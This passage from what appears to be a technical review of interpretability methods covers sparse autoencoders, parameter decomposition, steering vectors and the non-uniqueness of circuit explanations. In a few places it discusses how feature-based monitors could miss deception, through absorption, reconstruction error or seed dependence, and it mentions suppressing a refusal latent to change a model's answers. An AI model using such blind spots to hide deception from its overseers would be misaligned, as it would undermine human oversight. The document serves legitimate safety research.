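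Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable if circuits interfere. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each raise or lower a score by 0.01 at random on some input. Together they typically shift it by about 1. An optimiser that removes only the negative contributions shifts it by about 50, even though none of the parts does anything useful on that input. For this reason, Goodfire argues in the paper's appendix that demanding complete robustness would reject good decompositions. In its evaluations, the optimiser has to use the same removals on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in a single text. How much robustness an explanation needs is still an open question.

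Repeated runs do not find the same parts either. When Goodfire decomposed the model from different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. The parts match far better than chance, but not closely enough to suggest that the method has found a unique set of mechanisms.

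Editing is a more practical test. Braun and colleagues found a part that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its output vector so that the model would complete them with "o", making a surprised face. This worked without any training. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, with fewer side effects both near emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, fine-tuning still had fewer side effects near emoticons but did not beat the manual edit in other text. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable task. In a small hackathon project on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, results improved once the author limited training to the one part whose description mentioned only German.

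The largest uncertainty is whether the method will work on larger models. From the dimensions Goodfire gives, the helper network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the weights it helps explain. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model itself was trained on, and several settings needed extensive tuning. In their announcement, Braun and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, though Llama-3.1-70B is about a thousand times larger than the model they decomposed. They also expect the method to work poorly if many circuits in one layer are active on every token, because it separates mechanisms by when the model uses them.

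Premise 3 is therefore right about weights as training leaves them, but that does not mean the circuits cannot be separated. Parameter decomposition has made real progress on one small model, but it does not yet explain how the parts work together. The circuit diagrams of Braun and colleagues estimate how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but do not describe the function that connects them. Parts in different layers also still interact through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to have the same kind of interference.

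## Learned dictionaries and the assumption that features are directions

Compressed sensing can recover features in superposition only if their directions are already known. Learned dictionaries are the main attempt to find those directions. Their failures provide most of the evidence for premise 4, that such tools recover only part of what a network computes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

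A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on activation vectors from one place in a model, often hundreds of millions of them. They call its hidden units latents, a neutral name that leaves open whether these match the model's own features. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the latents' directions:

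$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

Latent $i$ reads the direction $e_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$, while $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, is a sparsity penalty that grows in proportion to the strength of each active latent. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy the vector coordinate by coordinate. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token.

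For a small example, take the three directions from the previous section: French at $(1, 0)$, code at $(0, 1)$ and chemistry at $(0.6, 0.8)$. One possible encoder is

$$z_{\text{French}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - \tfrac34 h_2),\quad z_{\text{code}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - \tfrac43 h_1),\quad z_{\text{chem}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(3h_1 + 4h_2 - 4).$$

A chemistry text produces the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder returns 0 for French, 0 for code and 1 for chemistry, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. A mixture of 0.6 French and 0.8 code would also rebuild it exactly. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.10 for the chemistry latent and 0.14 for the mixture, so training favours the chemistry latent.

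The same example shows two weaknesses. Lowering the chemistry latent from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training tends to make latent values slightly too low. The encoder also misses chemistry at half strength, when the vector is $(0.3, 0.4)$ and all three latents are 0. It must find the active features in a single step, whereas compressed sensing's search methods can compare different combinations.

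### What dictionaries found in large models

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs' training data contained only text. When the researchers raised a latent's activity, the model's output usually changed as the latent's description suggested.

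On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues describe their list of features as incomplete and warn against reading too much into latents for deception or power-seeking, because a model that represents lying is not necessarily lying.

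An SAE describes the model's state at one layer but not how the model computed it. Transcoders, which Turner and colleagues used to look for interference weights, extend SAEs to address this. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. If latent $i$ writes $d_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer reads $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$, where $z_i$ is the activity of $i$ and $d_i\cdot e_j$ is a virtual weight.

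An attribution graph maps these contributions for a single prompt. Anthropic builds its graphs from cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to their own layer and every later one. Extra "error nodes" add back whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly by construction. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

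Shi and colleagues collect figures on how much such graphs explain. In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 61% of the influence from input to output passed only through latents, and the other 39% passed through at least one error node. With ordinary transcoders of the same total size, the share passing only through latents was 37%, perhaps partly because the paths were longer and so more likely to include an error node. Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found this impression hard to quantify, but it suggests that successes such as the Dallas example are a minority.

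### What the reconstruction leaves out

Explained variance is a poor guide to how much of the model's ability an SAE captures, because the directions in which activations vary most may not be the ones the model relies on most. A more direct test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with that layer's activations set to zero.

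An SAE can score high on this scale while making the model's predictions much worse. Suppose the loss is 2 nats for the intact model, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with the activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or 91%, yet the probability of the correct token is typically 63% lower than in the intact model.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* proposes measuring the damage instead by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. Bushnaq estimates that inserting a single good SAE usually makes a model no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, from OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, which had 16 million latents. Explaining a circuit requires SAEs at several layers, which could do more damage.

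These figures are rough, because they depend on extrapolating from other models' scaling curves, and Bushnaq could not convert most published results. Researchers who replied to him broadly accepted the point, though one argued that SAEs could still be useful and that performance on practical tasks was a better measure. The conversion still matters for anyone who hopes to explain the abilities that distinguish a frontier model from a weaker one, since the SAE may lose those abilities.

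Larger dictionaries leave less variance unexplained, but perhaps only up to a point. Shi and colleagues cite a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of variance is $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$ for $n$ latents. The share is 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it would never fall below about 19%. This floor is an extrapolation, and better training methods could remove it. The error is also systematic, since its size can be predicted fairly well from the activation itself, and larger SAEs tend to do badly on the same passages as smaller ones.

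Part of the problem is that the training loss rewards reconstruction whether or not the model uses what the SAE reconstructs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) addresses this by training SAEs to preserve the model's output. According to Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction that barely affected the output after the first token. A version of the new method that was also trained to match later layers' activations had two. The method cut the increase in the model's loss by more than half at the same sparsity. But SAEs trained on the output alone learned different latents from run to run, and they changed how the model computed its output.

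SAEs often contain latents that are active on a large share of tokens. These dense latents seem to reflect something in the model rather than a failure of the sparsity penalty. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested this by removing the part of the activations that they represent and training a new SAE on the rest, which produced almost no dense latents. If so, part of what the model represents isn't sparse, contrary to what SAEs assume.

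### Different dictionaries from different seeds

If SAEs found the model's true features, training one twice should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if both its reading and its writing direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

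The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of their 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar latent in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, with a similarity of only 0.10. Plausible descriptions are weak evidence that a latent is real, since even SAEs trained on random networks can yield them. But if this latent is real, anyone who had trained only the other SAE would have missed it.

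The design of the SAE also affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older penalty-based SAEs than with TopK SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used penalty-based SAEs with only 3,072 latents for a control experiment. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in the other.

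Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents appeared in either nearly every run or almost none, with the first group larger. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the test compares only the directions that latents write, which makes it easier to pass.

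Removing unstable latents had a much smaller effect on both reconstruction and prediction than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their firing less often. The unstable latents also had more superficial descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy roughly the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. To see how this can happen, suppose one SAE finds three perpendicular directions and another finds

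$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right)$$

relative to those three. The new directions are also perpendicular to one another and fill the same three-dimensional space. Yet no new direction has a cosine above 0.67 with an old one, so at a threshold of 0.7 not a single latent would count as reproduced.

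This makes seed dependence less alarming, because the SAEs differ only in how they divide information that they all contain. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the most reproducible latents across several runs, with almost no loss of explained variance. However, their results on importance are averages over ordinary text. A latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour would have almost no effect on such an average, whether or not it was stable.

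### Splitting, absorption and the choice of size

When a larger dictionary splits a broad latent, such as one for mathematics, into narrower ones for algebra and geometry, the split may be helpful. But SAEs can also split features that have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial data set with two clusters, and therefore two true features. Over a wide range of penalty settings, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

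A more troublesome effect is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's function. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered it in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, and did so fairly well, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent fired instead, and its writing direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this second latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but ablating it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its writing direction.

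This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", two separate latents incur a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, while a single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent with exceptions for common words.

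Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE's latent for the more general feature switched off whenever the more specific feature was active. The features in this model have perpendicular directions, so absorption can occur even without superposition.

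Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35%, and wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. These rates come only from first-letter tasks, where the correct answer is easy to check, and depend on hand-chosen thresholds. This is a concern for monitoring because a latent for deception could look perfect in its strongest examples yet fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

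Matryoshka SAEs, a 2025 design, reduce the problem. The first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, and so must each larger part that contains it. A general latent in the first part therefore can't stay inactive on cases that later, specialised latents cover. Shi and colleagues report that this cut first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, with explained variance only two percentage points lower. However, the design did no better than others at recovering the known features of models trained on board games, so reducing absorption doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary.

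Leask and colleagues asked whether there is a right dictionary size. They moved latents from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones, using dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. Some of these latents, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others largely duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, in a more specific form.

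Larger dictionaries can combine features that smaller ones keep separate, so the largest dictionary available is not necessarily the best choice. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can reduce its sparsity penalty by using nine latents, one for each combination, but it then has no separate latent for blue.

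To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the writing directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. With about four parts per latent, these decompositions explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may be specific to each latent, and Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself uses the parts. Still, the result shows that many latents are not basic units. They recommend trying several SAE sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

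### Comparisons with simpler methods

A dictionary with all these flaws could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others used the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes.

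The researchers chose the best method for each task using validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They kept the test data out of this choice because, with so many SAE probes, some would have scored best on it by luck. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

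Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, where a list of ready-made concepts might make up for poor data. They tried very small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data, for example in language. SAE probes did better on some tasks but had no average advantage under any of these conditions.

*AxBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in a comparison of methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts. Steering means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, to bring out a concept or behaviour. The benchmark scores each response from 0 to 2, and a response must express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently to score well. Shi and colleagues give the averages for four of the methods:

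| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| A trained rank-one intervention on activations | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

Part of the gap comes from choosing the wrong latents. The benchmark relied on automatic descriptions, which usually describe what activates a latent, but a latent that detects a concept may not be good at producing it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled examples to choose latents instead, and those latents steered much better, though still not quite as well as prompting. This result undermines the claim that SAE directions are bad for steering, but the method loses the main attraction of SAEs, which was that they don't need labelled examples.

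Single latents can also have large effects. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the questions reduced its accuracy to 48%, and suppressing one latent for refusal raised it to 93%.

Both comparisons also start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. This may be their most valuable use, but neither benchmark measures it. Someone who discovers a concept this way can then collect examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

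### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs and most steering methods depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes two more precise claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah. The first is that a network represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors, and the second is that a vector's length represents the concept's intensity or the model's confidence that it is present. An SAE builds in both claims because it represents every activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength.

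A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis. Simple linear probes can detect a wide range of concepts, and adding a vector to a model's activations often has the intended effect, as with the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Hewitt accepts this evidence and calls the amount of linear structure surprising, but he objects to treating linearity as something safety work can depend on.

Some concepts clearly need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months likewise. One of these researchers explains, in a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that they found the circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. If day $k$ is at

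$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

then moving forward by three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. A latent that points towards Monday reads 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Tuesday. Someone who took length to mean confidence would think the model was fairly sure that Tuesday was Monday.

The circles are only a mild exception, because they lie in a plane and linear probes can still read them. Their role is also uncertain. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching the circle alone had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. GPT-2 also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Shi and colleagues also cite a toy model in which a similar circle appears when a layer must compress twelve correlated features, each a single number.

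Other representations follow more complicated curves. Shi and colleagues describe a model that tracks a character count along a curve, which a dictionary covers with many latents, each active on a short stretch. Among the latents for years in Llama 3.1 8B, some respond to the decade and others to the last digit. The description of each latent may be correct without showing that the latents belong together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry?* accepts that straight lines are not the universal units of a network's representations, but argues that SAE latents still help researchers find the curves.

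### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt's experiments challenge the two claims more directly. He used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers common language models towards one of four tasks, depending on its length. At one length, for example, it makes the model's responses negative in tone. If length meant intensity, a longer vector would only produce more of the same behaviour. He also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

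One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since an optimiser searched for them and the model may never produce anything similar. Hewitt replies that SAE directions and differences between averages are no more natural than these vectors, and that the optimised vectors steer better. He invites critics to propose a definition of naturalness that excludes his examples, and grants that this might be possible.

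The results are also compatible with features being directions if later layers apply thresholds to them. Suppose adding Hewitt's vector at length $\alpha$ raises feature A by $\alpha$ and feature B by $\alpha/2$. Each feature affects later layers only above 1, and B suppresses A when both are above 1. At length 1.5, A is 1.5 and B is 0.75, so only A has an effect. At length 3, A is 3 and B is 1.5, so B suppresses A. The same vector then steers towards two different behaviours depending on its length, even though each feature is a direction.

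Adding vectors can cause a similar problem. If two vectors each raise a third feature by 0.6, neither activates it alone, but together they raise it to 1.2 and activate it. Hewitt's results show that a vector can steer a model without representing the same concept at every length. They don't show how often this happens with the directions that a network uses itself. Increasing the strength of many ordinary SAE latents and recording how often the effect changes in kind would help estimate this.

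Less artificial steering vectors also sometimes fail. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computed such vectors from pairs of examples with and without a behaviour. Steering worked better when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions, and was unreliable when they did not. This suggests that the linear hypothesis approximates some behaviours reasonably well and others poorly, and that researchers can partly predict which.

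### If the assumption is only approximately true

Even if every feature were a direction, a single dictionary might not be able to contain them all. Bushnaq imagines a model with a thousand animal features in a space of 50 dimensions, which also correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. We can write the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j.$$

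Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants. Others read furriness to work out whether someone with allergies will have problems. The model therefore uses both sets of features. But if a dictionary included all 1,050 features at their correct strengths, they would add up to $2h$, so a dictionary that reconstructs $h$ accurately must get some of the strengths wrong. If it includes only the animals, the allergy circuit appears as a thousand small connections.

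One critic replied that the attributes are the true units in this example, because the model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that we could equally call neurons the true units, and that we should choose the description that makes the circuits simple. The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how common such cases are. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that a dictionary explains the statistical structure of the activations, which may differ from the variables the model computes with. This is a main argument for decomposing the weights instead, although researchers have so far applied that approach only to small models.

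Dictionaries remain useful if features are only approximately directions, but researchers should treat latents as leads to investigate. A latent's description holds for the range of strengths at which researchers have tested it, so steering at ten times the normal strength is weak evidence about its usual role. When several latents have similar directions or tend to fire together, the group may be a better unit of analysis than any one of them. If a feature lies along a curve, adding latents would cover it more fully but would not show that they together form a curve.

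Positive findings also deserve more trust than negative ones. An auditor who finds a latent for deception can test it by intervening on it and checking it against new examples. If no such latent turns up, the auditor has learned much less, because the concept might be in the reconstruction error, spread over several latents or absorbed by more specific ones. A dictionary trained from another random seed might also have included it.

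## When several explanations fit the same network

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can score about equally well and still contain different features. Premise 5 of the fragility argument is the similar but more general claim that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. To judge how serious this is, we need to separate three things people want from an explanation.

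An explanation is stable if it stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a slightly altered input. It is unique if the evidence and the stated criteria rule out every other explanation. It is faithful if it describes the computation the network actually performs.

An explanation can have one of these properties without another. A method that explains every output of a language model by highlighting the first word of the prompt is perfectly stable and always picks out exactly one word, but it has nothing to do with how the model works. By contrast, the output of a network that computes $|x|$ can be explained by the slope at the current input. The slope is 1 at $x = 0.01$ and −1 at $x = -0.01$, so a tiny change in the input reverses the explanation. Both explanations are still faithful, because the network's slope does change sign at zero.

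### Heat maps and single neurons

Researchers first ran into these problems with input attribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, collects the main results. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou found that small changes to an input could alter its heat map. That year, Dombrowski and colleagues constructed inputs that changed the heat map arbitrarily while leaving the network's output unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues had found the opposite fault in 2018, when some heat maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned.

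Better formulas can't fully solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods with two attractive properties. A method is complete if its scores for all input features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

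The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include complicated functions made of many pieces. Under these conditions, for any score a feature could receive and any way the output could respond to a small change in that feature, some model in the class has both. A test that uses only the score therefore does no better than random guessing at determining whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

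Suppose a loan model has a single feature, income, and its output is 5 for one applicant and 2 on average. Under completeness, the score for income must be 3, the difference between the two, whether the output is rising or falling with income at that point.

The theorem proves that misleading models exist, but not that training produces them. Anyone who wants to know the effect of a slightly higher income can also easily test it by changing the number and running the model again. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a related failure can occur even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

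The explanation of a neuron can depend on the dataset used to study it. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the examples that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model, and found that different datasets led to conflicting explanations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, attribute the conflict to subtle polysemanticity. For example, a neuron that responded to both chemistry and cooking would look like a chemistry neuron in a collection of scientific papers and a cooking neuron in a collection of recipes. Each description would be accurate for its dataset but incomplete.

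### Two neurons with interchangeable jobs

Even if an explanation is stable, a different one might fit just as well. A network with two neurons is enough to show this. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-\tfrac12), \qquad y = 3p - 4q.$$

| Inputs equal to 1 | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
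| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To describe the neurons as logic gates, we have to decide how active each must be to count as on. If $p$ is on from 1 upwards and $q$ only at 1.5, then $p$ computes OR, $q$ computes AND, and the output is "$p$ and not $q$". But if $p$ is on only at 2 and $q$ from 0.5 upwards, then $p$ computes AND, $q$ computes OR, and the output is "$q$ and not $p$". Both descriptions agree with every activation on every possible input, although they swap the two neurons' functions.

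To test whether $p$ computes OR or AND, we can run the network with both inputs at 0 but set $p$ to 1, the value it has when only one input is 1. The output becomes 3, which we count as a 1 because it is above a cut-off of ½. We would expect this if $p$ computes OR, since a value of 1 then means that $p$ is on. If $p$ computed AND, it would still be off at 1, and the output should have stayed at 0.

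Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They replace part of the network's state with the corresponding part from another input, make the matching change in the proposed algorithm, and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the outputs match. In this network, the description with $p$ as OR scores 100%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory that includes this method as a common language for mechanistic explanations, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internal workings.

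It can also be unclear which neurons belong in an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two neurons, A and B, both copy the input $X$, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly if we set B to 0, and so does a circuit with only B if we set A to 0. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't decide between them. Swapping A and B changes nothing about the network, so no preference that treats them alike can decide either.

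More interventions distinguish the circuits here too. If we force A to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons passes every test.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often several explanations fit the same network, using trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

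They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, as we did for $p$ and $q$. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas that the network was deep enough to implement. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the search found 159 perfect mappings between the two formulas and the network's neurons.

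The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but adding gates beyond about four brought no further reduction.

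The figure of 45,543 overstates the disagreement, because a working circuit with one unnecessary neuron added counts as another circuit, and many labellings may differ in only one gate. The tests were also relatively weak. The circuits only had to work by themselves, and the labels only had to match the activations, which was not enough to distinguish OR from AND in our two-neuron network. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they had already passed intervention tests.

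Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that choosing the simplest candidate did not produce a unique one in their experiments. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why. The only larger network they tested was a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

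Language models have too many neurons to search this way. Six neurons have 64 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, while Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Better search methods help only up to a point. In 2024, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed that many of these search problems, including finding the smallest circuit that works, are computationally intractable in the worst case. Méloux and colleagues cite this as a possible fundamental limit. Ordinary trained networks may be easier than the worst case, and approximate methods do find small circuits in them, but they usually cannot show that no smaller circuit exists, or that no different circuit of the same size would work as well.

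### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The interchange interventions above replaced the values of single neurons. If features are directions, a researcher needs to replace part of an activation vector $h$ that does not line up with any neuron. The usual method applies an invertible mapping $\phi$ to $h$, replaces some of the coordinates of $\phi(h)$, and then applies the inverse mapping. In practice $\phi$ is nearly always linear, in effect a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear mappings.

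Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five conditions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output.
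- The network must be large enough to arrange the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network must solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable in practice, though they note settings in which the second or third fails.

This result is possible because every input produces distinct activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore identify the input, compute what the algorithm's variables should be, and choose activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that is attributed to the network in the explanation.

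The mappings in the experiments were themselves neural networks. The language-model task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had a single internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, it perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models had not learned the task even after training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less accurately.

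Linear mappings were more discriminating. On the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to favour linear mappings here, but say that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear mappings may also miss features that are not linear. A more flexible mapping might find such features, but there is no principled limit on how flexible it should be.

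Testing a mapping on new cases is a useful check. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would carry over to unseen inputs. The result is therefore less damaging to explanations that researchers have tested on new kinds of examples.

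*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different steering vectors have the same effect on a model's behaviour, so a vector that works need not be the direction the model itself uses. The ambiguity disappears if we make further assumptions, such as sparsity or consistency between layers. As with linear mappings, we can't identify a single explanation from the evidence without assuming something about how the model stores information.

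### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain areas whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

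*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same weakness. In its simplest demonstration, a probe predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, using the activations of a BERT model that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on many random versions of a network and counting how often they score as well as the trained one. With $B$ random versions, the p-value is

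$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions scoring at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

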